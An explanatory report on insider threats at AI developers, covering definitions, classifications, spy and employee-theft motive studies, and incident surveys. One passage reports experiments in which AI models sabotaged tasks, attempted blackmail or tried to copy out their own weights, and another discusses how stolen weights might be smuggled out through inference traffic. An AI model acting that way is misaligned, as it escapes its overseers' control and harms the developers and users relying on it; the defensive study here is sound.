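# Insider Threats at AI Developers: Types, Motives and Evidence

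## What counts as an insider threat, and how insiders are classified

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation harms it, on purpose or not. The person may be an employee, a contractor, a repair technician with a badge or an engineer on loan from a supplier. Insiders already have a working password and some idea of where the valuable things are, which an outside attacker would have to obtain. Governments have mostly studied spies and leakers, while companies have mostly studied fraud, sabotage and departing staff who take trade secrets.

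Insider threats matter to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because much of what they own is information that a person can copy and take while the original stays in place. The most notable examples are model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better.

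Bishop and Gates noted in *Defining the Insider Threat* that government agencies, research organisations, universities and banks had all worked on the problem without agreeing on a consistent definition of an insider. They argued that this held back research on detection.

### Official definitions

Three American definitions are in wide use. The one with the longest research behind it comes from CERT, a programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has studied insider cases since 2001. The seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) gives CERT's current definition of an insider threat: the potential for someone who "has or had authorized access" to an organisation's critical assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could hurt the organisation. Assets include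 people, buildings, data and equipment. The guide uses "insider risk" to mean the likelihood of such an event combined with its impact.

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider more broadly, as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Its examples include vendors, custodians, repair staff, and the people who develop an organisation's products and know what makes them valuable. Insiders may cause harm through "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts". CISA also has a narrower definition that concerns harm to its parent department, but it suggests the general one for organisations outside government.

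US agencies that handle classified information follow a national policy that defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a US government resource. The threat is that this person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The National Insider Threat Task Force, an interagency body established by executive order in October 2011, reprints the policy in its *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011).

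| Definition | Former staff | Contractors | Unintended harm | Knowledge without access | Harm to what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT, in Gardner and colleagues | Included | Included | Included | Not mentioned | The organisation |
| CISA, general wording | Included | Included, with vendors and repair staff | Included | Included | The organisation |
| National Insider Threat Task Force | Not mentioned | Included, as "employees" | Included if "unwitting" | Not mentioned | US national security |

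All three definitions include contractors. CERT's covers any "individual", which *Insider Threat Overview* (Costa and Ditmore, 2022) specifies includes temporary staff, contractors and trusted business partners. The national policy defines "employee" to include contractors, subcontractors, licensees and grantees. A definition that left out contractors would exclude Edward Snowden, who took classified files from the US National Security Agency while working there as a contractor.

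The definitions differ on former staff. CERT and CISA include people who used to have access, while the national policy includes only those who have it now. This omission matters somewhat less for a government agency, because clearances and the duties attached to them are separately governed by law. A company has less protection of this kind. Its former employees may still have a working login, old files or knowledge they remember, and a definition limited to current access would miss them all.

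All three definitions count at least some unintended harm, but "unwittingly" and "unintentionally" differ slightly in meaning. A fact sheet from the National Insider Threat Task Force describes unwitting insiders as people whom an adversary deceives into serving its ends. An employee who props open a secure door to make carrying boxes easier has not been deceived. CISA's wording clearly covers that employee. The national policy does too if "unwittingly" means "without knowing what harm would follow", which is the natural reading, though the policy does not specify it.

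The broad definition of insider threat is fairly recent. *Decoding Insider Threat*, from the security training organisation SANS, quotes an earlier CERT definition of the malicious insider that required a person to exceed or misuse access intentionally, and adds that most people still have deliberate harm in mind when they use the term. Gardner and colleagues note that CERT has since updated its definition to cover unintentional threats and workplace violence. Britain's protective security authority, NPSA, has also broadened its definition. Until May 2023, it defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It now counts anyone with past or present access or knowledge as an insider, and uses a separate term, "insider event", for the harmful activity.

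These changes affect how one reads the evidence. NPSA used the older wording for its 2009 and 2013 insider data studies, so they excluded careless staff. CERT's collection of more than 3,000 incidents includes only cases in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. Carelessness seldom ends in court, so the collection is a better guide to deliberate insiders than to everyone covered by CERT's definition.

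The national policy also covers only classified information, and most of what AI developers hold is not classified. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) suggests that agencies can apply the same practices to sensitive unclassified material, but it does not require private companies to do so.

Lawful whistleblowing and open dissent are not insider threats. The 2011 executive order that created insider threat programmes bars those programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

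In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose extending the definition beyond human beings. They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and action that damages national security. They argue that because the usual definitions do not require intent, an AI model working on a government network can satisfy both. Their concern is misaligned models, whose goals depart from what their developers or users intended, and they cite experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail or tried to copy out their own weights. They concede that behaviour in a contrived test need not recur in ordinary use. Most current rules apply to "a person" or to "personnel", which in their view leaves models uncovered. The obvious objection is that motive and deterrence do not apply to models in the same way. A model has no debts, no career and no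 fear of prison, while the US standards for human insiders rely heavily on foreign travel reports, financial disclosures and polygraph results. Morey Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust makes a related point in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), observing that poorly governed AI agents can expose data with no human intent involved. The objection weakens the claim that the two risks are "functionally indistinguishable". It has less force against the practical advice, because adversarial testing, monitoring and limits on access do not depend on knowing what an insider wants. CISA has not adopted the idea. Its September 2026 guide covers AI that outsiders use to deceive staff, but not AI systems as insiders.

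### Four axes of classification

A definition establishes who counts as an insider threat, but it doesn't distinguish a spy from an administrator who emails the wrong file by mistake. Four characteristics help to classify insiders: their state of mind, what they did, how they came to do it, and what their position let them access. These vary independently enough to be treated as separate axes.

**State of mind.** A malicious insider knowingly misuses access to take, reveal or damage something, whether or not they act out of spite. CISA ties intentional threats to personal gain or a grievance, which describes fraudsters well but is a poor fit for people who leak out of conviction. Counterintelligence officers classify motives separately, as money, ideology, coercion and ego (MICE).

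A coerced insider also acts knowingly, but under a threat to themselves or someone else. CISA's list of types doesn't include coerced insiders, but *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* lists "externally coerced" people alongside malicious and negligent ones. The distinction is useful because someone under threat may want to be caught, or at least helped. A safe way to report the threat could therefore prevent the harm, though it wouldn't stop a willing thief.

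A negligent insider causes harm unintentionally, through carelessness or error. CISA divides this group in two: those it calls negligent know the policy and ignore it, for instance by putting off security updates, while accidental insiders make honest mistakes, such as mistyping an email address. The distinction has some practical value because *Malicious Insider Threats* recommends different remedies, with better training and procedures for honest mistakes and stronger engagement with work for neglect. Some academic classifications are finer. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024), a review of the research literature, describes one that adds "mischievous" insiders, who cause harm without malicious intent, alongside negligent ones.

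An unwitting insider is an employee whom an outsider tricks into helping with an attack. The outsider may send a false invoice, pose as a colleague who has lost a password, or pretend to be a recruiter, and the employee complies in good faith. Carelessness may make the trick easier, but a patient and well-funded attacker can also fool a careful person. Treating every victim as negligent would hide how skilled some attacks are.

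The main types of **act** are theft, espionage, sabotage, fraud and disclosure. Theft means taking something of value, including intellectual property. Espionage means covertly obtaining confidential information for a foreign state or another outside party. It overlaps with theft, and often the only difference is who receives the information. Sabotage means deliberately damaging equipment, data or operations. At an AI developer, it could include secretly altering a model so that it misbehaves under certain conditions. Fraud means using access to obtain money or other benefits by deceit. Disclosure means revealing information to people who should not have it, whether to a journalist, to a rival or publicly online.

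A single episode can involve several of these acts, so it is better to record every act than to choose one. An administrator, for example, might steal a file, sell it and then delete the logs. Official lists also mix acts with states of mind. The scenarios that Gardner and colleagues draw from CERT's cases include intellectual property theft, sabotage and fraud, but also "unintentional incidents", which describes a state of mind and could apply to almost any kind of loss. INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats*, from an alliance of intelligence agencies and contractors, similarly lists accidental disclosures alongside sabotage and theft.

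Insiders can be classified by **origin**. A placed agent takes a job to spy or steal for an outside party. A recruited employee already worked there when an outside party persuaded, paid or pressured them to help. A self-starting insider decides alone, and may look for a buyer or patron afterwards. Self-starting insiders are easy to underrate because stories about espionage tend to begin with a recruiter. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, a training text for US defence staff, cites a report on known American spies in which 70% had volunteered. That figure covers only spies whom the authorities identified inside government, so it may not apply to a software company. It still shows that waiting for a foreign approach is the wrong way to look for insiders.

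An insider's origin determines whether a defence is needed before or after hiring. Pre-hiring checks may catch a placed agent, but they can do very little about an employee who was honest when hired and is approached four years later. Classification by origin mostly applies to insiders who know what they are doing. An employee who accidentally loses a laptop has not been recruited to do it, and when an outsider uses an unwitting insider, the initiative comes entirely from the outsider.

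Insiders can be classified by their level of access. The lowest level is people who can enter a building but have no account on its systems, followed by ordinary office users, engineers who can read source code, researchers who work with model weights, and administrators who can grant access to others or switch off the logs. Job titles are a poor guide to access, since a junior administrator may have more of it than a vice-president.

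*Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of insider taxonomies, describes Bishop and Gates's distinction between two kinds of insider. One kind breaks a policy using access they legitimately have, for example by sending a confidential file to an outsider. The other uses legitimate access to gain further access they were never given, for example by exploiting a flaw to obtain an administrator's powers. The second approach takes more skill and leaves more evidence. Insiders who already have the highest level of access don't need it. Pistillo and colleagues describe the case of Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for San Francisco's technology department, who denied others administrative control over parts of the city's network. He already had that control as part of his job. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar distinction between basic and sophisticated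 insiders.

### Why one list is not enough

Security firms and surveys often classify insiders as malicious, negligent or compromised. Haber used this classification when commenting on CISA's revised guide in 2026. The first two terms describe an employee's state of mind, but "compromised" usually means that an outsider has taken over a real employee's account. It therefore describes who is using the account, whatever the employee's own state of mind.

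An employee who sells a password to a criminal gang is malicious. One who types it into a fake login page after ignoring three warnings is negligent, and one who types it into a fake page that would have fooled anyone is unwitting. The account is compromised in all three cases and the gang gets the same access, but the first case calls for the police, the second for discipline or training, and the third for a login system that a fake page cannot defeat. An employee who hands over the password because someone has threatened their family does not fit properly into any of these categories.

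Under the definitions above, when an outsider uses an employee's login, the insider is the employee, not the outsider. Some tallies nevertheless count any misuse of a staff account as an insider incident, while others count only what staff did themselves. Two surveys can therefore report very different shares of "malicious" insiders even if behaviour at the companies they asked was the same.

Longer lists do not solve the problem if their categories still rest on different criteria. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security firm Above Security, told Security Magazine that an insider can be malicious, careless, compromised, coerced or unaware of helping an attacker. Four of these are states of mind, but "compromised" describes the insider's account. CISA's classification begins with intentional and unintentional threats, then adds "collusive" and "third-party" ones. Collusion means working with an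 outsider, and third-party status depends on who employs the person, so a contractor who takes a bribe from criminals would be an intentional, collusive and third-party threat at once.

Investigators usually learn the act and the level of access first, because logs record which account did what. Establishing whether the account's owner was behind it takes longer. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity firm SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, malice, a simple mistake and a hijacked account are very hard to tell apart. Lists such as "malicious, negligent or compromised" survive because they give investigators reasonable questions for the first day of an inquiry, but they are poor categories for counting cases afterwards.

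### One case on all four axes

An engineer who copies design files to a private account shortly before joining a rival fits a familiar pattern. In the CERT data that Gardner and colleagues present, going to work for a competitor is the most common concerning behaviour, with 89 incidents, and email is the most common way for data to leave, with 141. Both counts come from cases that reached a legal finding, so they are a poor guide to engineers who took files and were never pursued.

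The engineer's state of mind is most likely malicious, because the engineer knows that the files belong to the employer and takes them anyway. Other facts could change that classification. Someone who backs up an entire work folder to save family photographs, and copies the designs too, is negligent. Someone who sends "samples of past work" to a fake recruiter is unwitting, at least if an honest person would have had no reason to doubt the request. An engineer who takes the files because a foreign official has made an implied threat against their parents is coerced.

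The act is theft of intellectual property. It is also espionage if the files are meant for a foreign government, and disclosure if the engineer later shows them to new colleagues or posts them online. The engineer's origin is classified as self-starting if the theft was their own idea, perhaps to make a good start in the new job. If the rival asked for the files as part of the offer, the engineer is a recruited employee. If the rival had arranged the original job for this purpose, the engineer would be a placed agent, and the operation would take much longer and cost much more.

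Classification by level of access depends on how the engineer got the files. If they were part of the engineer's daily work, the copying violated a policy but bypassed no technical barrier, and a monitoring system can detect the copying only from its timing, volume and destination. If the engineer borrowed a colleague's account to reach another team's designs, that is a second violation, and somebody is more likely to notice.

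The case also shows how the official definitions differ. The engineer is a current employee when copying the files, so all three definitions apply. When the engineer opens the files at the rival six months later, the CERT and CISA definitions still apply, but a definition limited to present access does not. If the engineer had taken no files and only remembered how the design works, a possibility which matters for AI developers, only CISA's definition would plainly apply, because it refers to an insider's "understanding" of the organisation.

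### What AI developers hold

Weights, the end product of training, are stored in very large files. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes and would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed. A developer can limit where these files exist and let most staff use the model through an interface that doesn't give them the files. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) counts the size of the weights and the predictable form of a model's output as advantages for the defender. However, users expect to make enormous numbers of requests every day, and an attacker could hide stolen data in that traffic.

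The size of the weights protects less against insiders than that suggests. The same paper models an attacker who controls a server and tries to smuggle the weights out through its answers. It excludes uploads through a developer's laptop and physical theft of the machine that holds the model, which an insider might well prefer. Two terabytes is a lot to hide in network traffic, but it fits on a portable drive. The weights must also be present wherever the model runs, so a popular model cannot be kept in a single secure location.

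The theft of model weights has severe consequences that are hard to undo. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that whoever obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights to openly published weights, except that stolen weights may come without any of the precautions of a planned release and are held by people who face none of a company's legal or commercial constraints. It found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one has reasons to keep quiet.

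An algorithmic insight might be a way to make training more stable, a recipe for mixing data, or the knowledge that an expensive approach does not work. Part of it is recorded in code and documents, and the rest is in people's heads. The core of a valuable insight may fit on a single page or in a conversation over dinner, so limits on file transfers cannot stop it from leaking. In the CERT data, information left by word of mouth in 42 incidents, fewer than by email, removable media, paper or the web, but speech is also the route least likely to leave evidence that a court could examine.

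Protecting insights therefore means regulating people more than machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a framework from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes measures that affect remote work, travel and communication, some of which might need government support and years of preparation. It leaves each developer to decide which insights warrant such measures by weighing an insight's value and potential for misuse against the expense and drawbacks of protecting it. The right level of protection also depends on the adversary. Researchers who cannot discuss their work freely do it more slowly, and some will leave and take what they know with them.

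The two assets therefore expose a developer to different people. A company can restrict access to weights to a small group, and someone who copies them to a private drive can rarely claim it was an accident. Much of the technical staff knows the insights because they need them for their work, and people routinely take them to other companies when they change jobs. Even the person concerned may find it hard to separate general skill from a former employer's secrets. A thief who takes weights gets one finished model, which loses value as better ones appear. A rival with the right insight still has to find the computing power and engineers to use it, but can apply it to every model it trains afterwards.

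## Why insiders act: studies of caught spies and workplace offenders

Most evidence about insiders' motives comes from caught spies and from employees prosecuted for crimes against a company. Well before anyone counted cases, intelligence officers explained why people betray an employer by citing money, ideology, coercion and ego, an account known as MICE. Later studies mostly use some version of it. *The Psychology of Espionage* (2014) traces it in print to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States in 1979.

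### MICE

The money motive includes whatever a person wants money for, such as school fees or a way out of the country. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Randy Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, gives the example of Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who sold secrets to the Americans to support both a wife and a mistress. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with a salary under $70,000, sold secrets to Moscow for about $2.7 million. He paid cash for a house that cost over half a million dollars and drove a new Jaguar to work, which helped expose him.

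Some insiders spy for ideological reasons. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, worked for Cuba for more than 16 years without a salary. Kim Philby of Britain's MI6 spied unpaid for the Soviet Union for decades. Both earned promotions at their agencies while they were spying.

The C stands for coercion or compromise. An outsider may threaten to expose an insider's affair or crime, or offer to help with a mistake the insider is desperate to hide. Burkett writes that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents are resentful and do only as much as they must. That objection applies to relationships meant to last for years, and would matter much less to a criminal who needs only one password.

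Ego is the least clearly defined of the four motives. It includes the wish for recognition, the taste for excitement and, in Burkett's account, revenge by people who feel their employer has wronged them. Some versions of the list treat grievance as a fifth motive, which is sensible because employers can address grievances. Ego is also hard to separate from ideology. In an essay on insider spies, John Irvin argues that a cause mainly gives the spy a feeling of righteousness or superiority, along with an excuse. This claim is hard to test because sincere believers also tend to enjoy feeling that they are right.

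### RASCLS

Burkett argues that MICE is too simple to explain what agents do. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington intending to make a single sale, for $50,000, to avoid bankruptcy. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence there, paid him, then assured him that his safety was the KGB's only real concern and that, to protect him, it needed to know who might inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. His need for money explains why he went to the embassy, but not why he gave away so much more than he had planned to sell.

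In place of MICE, Burkett proposes six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, known together as RASCLS:

- Reciprocation: people feel obliged to return a favour. A recruiter might help with a visa application and ask for something small later.
- Authority: people tend to comply with someone who appears to have rank or resources, such as the power to hire well-paid consultants.
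- Scarcity: an offer seems more valuable if it may soon disappear, so a recruiter urges a quick decision.
- Commitment and consistency: people like their actions to match what they have already done. Someone who has handed over an internal telephone directory finds the next request easier to accept.
- Liking: people trust those who resemble them and praise them. The recruiter tries to become a friend and eventually a confidant.
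- Social proof: people in an unfamiliar situation copy others, so it helps to mention earlier agents who did the same thing safely.

The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, shows how the two lists fit together. Katherine Herbig describes it in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017). Bergersen was thinking of leaving government for a lucrative consulting job when he met Tai-Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman secretly collecting information for a Chinese official. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and offered him a partnership in a defence consulting firm that Kuo claimed to be setting up in Taiwan. Kuo first asked for open reports and later for classified ones. Bergersen believed the reports were all going to Taiwan.

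An investigator using MICE would class Bergersen's motive as money, with some ego. One using RASCLS would point to the favours, the friendship and the gradually larger requests. The two can be used together, because MICE classifies what a person wants and RASCLS describes how a recruiter persuades. RASCLS is much less useful for explaining self-starting insiders, who decide to act without a recruiter. Burkett's evidence is also indirect. Burkett takes the results of Cialdini's experiments, which concerned everyday requests, and applies them to famous spy cases in hindsight, without comparing recruiters who used the principles with recruiters who did not.

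### American spies since 1947

The longest-running count of motives comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre founded in 1986 after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker. Herbig's 2017 study, the fourth in the series, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. It groups them by when they began: 68 in 1947–1979, 74 in 1980–1989 and 67 in 1990–2015. Several coders, working over many years, used a detailed codebook and took the facts largely from press reports, biographies and other open sources. They ranked a person's motives if there was more than one and the evidence allowed it.

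The table gives the share of people in each period for whom the coders recorded each motive, at any strength. The shares come from Herbig's counts and add up to more than 100% because many people had several motives.

| Motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Ingratiation | 9% | 16% | 33% |
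| Recognition or ego | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, so it is broader than ideology. "Ingratiation" means wanting to please or help someone, which doesn't clearly fit any of the MICE categories. A third of the most recent group had this motive, which somewhat supports Burkett's emphasis on liking.

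Money is still the most common motive, but it is now rarely the only one. The coders identified money as the sole motive for 29% of the earliest group, 35% of the 1980s group and 10% of the most recent group. Over the same periods, the share of people with several motives rose from 35% to 54% and then 67%. Some of that rise may reflect better information, since the press and the courts publish far more about a recent defendant than about someone who began spying in 1955.

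The importance of money since 1990 depends heavily on how one counts. Money was the sole motive for 10% of people, the sole or main motive for 37%, and at least one motive for 55%. The study's summary gives 28%, which is money's share of all the motives recorded but could easily be mistaken for a share of people. Burkett, using the 2008 study in the same series, gives money as the motive for 47% of the earliest spies and 74% of those in the 1980s. Herbig's later figures for money as the sole or main motive are 44% and 63%, respectively.

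The decline in money as a motive since the 1980s is probably real, but the change in the sample exaggerates it. In the first two periods, about 95% of the offenders had committed classic espionage, in which someone passes national security information to a foreign government. After 1990 that share fell to 78%, as prosecutors brought more cases over leaks, export violations, economic espionage and work as an unregistered foreign agent. Journalists seldom pay the people who leak to them, so a shift towards leakers would lower the share of offenders motivated by money even if the motives of classic spies had not changed.

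Few of the recent spies made much money from their crimes. Of the 50 whose payments are known, 68% received nothing and none received a million dollars. But being unpaid is poor evidence of selflessness. Across all three periods, the authorities stopped about half of the unpaid offenders before they could hand anything over, and about a quarter had acted from ideology or loyalty to another country.

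Herbig classifies 59% of those who began spying after 1990 as volunteers, somewhat below the 70% in the defence training text mentioned earlier. Friends or relatives recruited 11 of the other 27, and foreign intelligence services recruited the remaining 16, about a quarter of the whole group.

Whether a spy volunteered or was recruited is a separate question from whether they turned before or after being hired. A volunteer could apply for a job already intending to spy, and a recruit could have been honest when hired. Montes is Burkett's example of an ideological spy, and her beliefs may explain why she persisted, but Cuban intelligence found her through a friend from graduate school, Marta Rita Velazquez. The two women travelled to Cuba for training in 1985, before starting their careers as civil servants and spies, so no programme for keeping existing staff content would have stopped Montes.

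### Employees who steal from companies

Spies are an imperfect guide to the staff of a private company. Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme offers a closer comparison in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), by Moore, Cappelli and colleagues. They analysed 48 thefts that were committed and prosecuted in the United States and documented well enough to study. Of the thieves, 56% held technical jobs. After long group discussions, the researchers settled on two patterns in the cases.

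The first is the "entitled independent", an employee who acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. There were 27 of them. Typically, the employee has worked on a product, comes to regard it as partly their own, suffers a disappointment such as a refused raise, and receives an offer from elsewhere. A third used the information to get a new job or help a new employer, and 37% had no specific plan but took it in case it proved useful. Only 22% made any explicit attempt to deceive their employer.

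In the "ambitious leader" pattern, with 21 cases, a leader recruits insiders to steal for a larger purpose. The leader may be an outsider, or a manager who wants to take a whole team to a rival. About half of these insiders planned a competing product or wanted to take clients, 38% were working with a competitor they planned to join, and 10% sold the information to a competitor. The thefts needed more preparation because in about half of the cases the lead insider had access to only part of the material.

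| | Entitled independent | Ambitious leader |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
| Took material from their own area of work | 74% | 86% |
| Helped to develop what they took | 37% | 62% |
| Explicit deception | 22% | 43% |

Twelve of the 48 thefts were meant to benefit a foreign government or company, and Moore and colleagues place all twelve in the ambitious leader group. They count the pull of another country as implicit recruitment, even where nobody had approached the insider. The group therefore includes some people who would be self-starting insiders under the terms used here.

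The evidence for entitlement is weaker than the evidence for timing. Moore and colleagues rely on interviews in some cases, and on the finding that 60% of the lone thieves had either helped to develop the material or signed an agreement about who owned it. But an employee who signed such an agreement had good reason to know that the work belonged to the company. The researchers also suggest that lone thieves are more likely to take work from their own area that they helped to create, but in their own counts the ambitious leader group more often took work from their own area and more often took work they had helped to create.

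A later, much larger CERT collection suggests that outside recruitment is uncommon in ordinary workplace crime. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers roughly 1,100 insiders who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or other misuse, mostly drawn from US federal criminal cases. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14% of them, and competitors only 2.4%. The collection leaves out espionage, so the gap between 14% and Herbig's 41% partly reflects which crimes each study counted.

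British work also finds mixed motives. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), NPSA's predecessor, carried out the 2013 insider data study mentioned earlier. CPNI's *Insider Threat in a Pandemic* (2021), guidance that draws on its wider research, says that having more than one motive is common, that financial gain is the most frequent primary motive, and that disgruntlement is a significant factor. It ranks these without giving percentages, so it supports the order in Herbig's data but not the size of the differences. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015) uses the data study to warn employers that staff who meant no harm when they joined can change loyalties later. It lists personal problems and insecure employment among the risk factors, along with poor management and weak grievance procedures, which employers can control.

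### How far the studies can be trusted

All of these studies count only people who were caught, and some offenders are easier to catch than others. Ames spent his money conspicuously. Many volunteers contact foreign embassies, even though the press has widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances and tries to tap the telephones. A trained agent who takes no money and already has a secure way to communicate is harder to find. Espionage files therefore probably overrepresent volunteers and people who wanted money.

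Among company thieves, the bias may run the other way. Moore and colleagues point out that an ambitious leader has to recruit colleagues, gain extra access and tell lies, all of which an employer can notice. A lone engineer who copies familiar files in the last week of work may seem to be doing their job. Companies can also settle disputes privately, and those disputes never enter a collection of prosecutions. For both reasons, the true proportion of lone thieves is probably higher than 27 in 48.

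The crimes a study covers can almost determine the motive it finds. In *Insider Threats* (2005), the security writer Bruce Schneier made this criticism of an earlier CERT study of 49 attacks. He argued that revenge was bound to be the leading motive because the study covered attacks on information systems, most of them destructive, and that a study of embezzlers would have found a different one. The 2019 figures support his criticism. Only 51 insiders, or 4.6%, showed signs of being disgruntled, and 34 of those had committed sabotage. According to a chapter of CERT's handbook published by InformIT, one distinct pattern fitted almost every sabotage case, while theft of intellectual property needed two.

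None of these counts includes a comparison group of employees who had the same motives and did nothing. Suppose that 1,000 engineers resign from a company, 330 of them dissatisfied, and that three, including one of the dissatisfied engineers, take files. About a third of both the thieves and the honest leavers were dissatisfied, so knowing that an engineer is dissatisfied would not help the company decide whom to watch. Moore and colleagues say that their percentages cannot be generalised to other cases. The cases can still show how a theft develops and where somebody might have noticed.

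Statements of motive are also suspect. Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime, because people who have been caught tend to remember their intentions as better than they were, but for some offenders only a later account exists. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii, gave classified information to a much younger Chinese woman he was having an affair with, and at sentencing his lawyer said he had acted out of love. Bergersen denied that money was his main motive and blamed drink and gambling. Both explanations may be partly true, but they may also have been meant to win leniency from a judge.

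A truthful answer can also be hard to code. Ames later said in an interview that he spied for the money, because having it meant he was not a failure. A coder could reasonably record his motive as money, ego or both. Herbig acknowledges that ranking motives from written sources is subjective, so small differences between motives deserve little weight. Larger differences, such as the fall in people who spied only for money, are harder to attribute to coding.

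The low figure for coercion deserves more trust than most. Defendants have a strong reason to claim they were coerced, since it might reduce their sentence, yet the coders recorded coercion for only 2 of the 67 most recent offenders, and never as the main motive. Still, an offender with relatives in a foreign official's power might hide the coercion to protect them.

### Predictions for well-paid technical staff

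Employees of AI developers are younger and better paid than the typical American spy, and few handle classified information. The thefts CERT studied are the closest match, but they are old and come from many industries. The studies still support several predictions if applied cautiously.

If engineers at AI developers behave like the people in the CERT cases, about half of those caught stealing will have taken material within a month of resigning, and most will have taken it from their own area of work. Several thefts by employees with no plan to leave, or by people who broke into unrelated projects, would count against this prediction.

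Money should be a motive in many cases, but rarely the only one. It should usually take the form of a better job or a stake in a new company, and seldom cash from a stranger. High pay should reduce theft driven by financial need but may not reduce theft driven by ambition, and equity could either increase or reduce theft. Cases of heavily indebted researchers selling files would suggest that ordinary bribery matters more than the CERT data imply.

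Most malicious insiders will probably act on their own initiative, while a sizeable minority will be recruited. Placed agents are likely to be rare among known cases, but this is the weakest of the predictions because competent placed agents are also the hardest to catch. Thefts that stand to benefit a foreign government or company will probably take longer to plan and involve accomplices more often. Recruiters are likely to use friendship, paid consulting and job offers much more often than threats.

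Disgruntlement is likely to motivate sabotage more often than theft. Loyalty to a cause may motivate leaks more often than it motivates either, particularly if staff hold strong views about AI itself. If angry employees turn out to commit most thefts of technical secrets, then AI developers differ from the companies in CERT's files, and the older studies are a poor guide to them.

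## Incident surveys and breach datasets: how common and costly each type is

Studies of spies and prosecuted employees mostly cover people who acted deliberately. For careless and deceived staff, the main evidence comes from three yearly publications. *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), by the Ponemon Institute, a private research firm, is a survey of organisations that have had insider incidents. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools case records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurance brokers and police forces. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), a study also carried out by Ponemon, estimates what breaches cost their victims.

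### Samples and definitions

The Ponemon Institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations and analysed 7,490 incidents. Its study counts as an insider incident anything that diminishes an organisation's core data, networks or systems, including attacks by outsiders who have stolen an employee's login. Every organisation in the sample had at least one material insider incident, so the study cannot show how likely a company is to have one.

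Verizon collected data on 31,861 incidents from the year to the end of October 2025, counting any event that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Of these, 22,625 were breaches, in which data was confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. An employee who only wipes a server has therefore caused an incident but not a breach. Verizon counts contractors and interns as internal but, unlike the CERT and CISA definitions, treats former employees as external.

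IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) uses a sample of 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). That range excludes both small leaks and the very largest breaches.

### Shares by type

The Ponemon Institute attributes 53% of incidents to negligent staff (an average of 13.8 per organisation), 27% to malicious insiders (6.3) and 20% to credential theft (5.3). Those averages add up to 25.4, but 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations come to only 21.2 each, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* calls the third group "outsmarted" employees, as credential theft often begins with deceiving a member of staff.

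Verizon found an internal actor in 12% of breaches. Most of these were either "miscellaneous errors" (1,750 breaches, or 7.7% of the total) or "privilege misuse" (766 breaches, or 3.4%). The most common errors were sending data to the wrong person, leaving a data store open to the internet and losing something that held data. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse breaches. A typical example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each.

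Verizon treats an outsider who tricks an employee as the actor, so its data has no separate category for deceived employees. Among breaches that involved neither error nor misuse, 16% began with phishing, 13% with abuse of credentials, and 6% with pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to persuade the victim to help, often by telephone.

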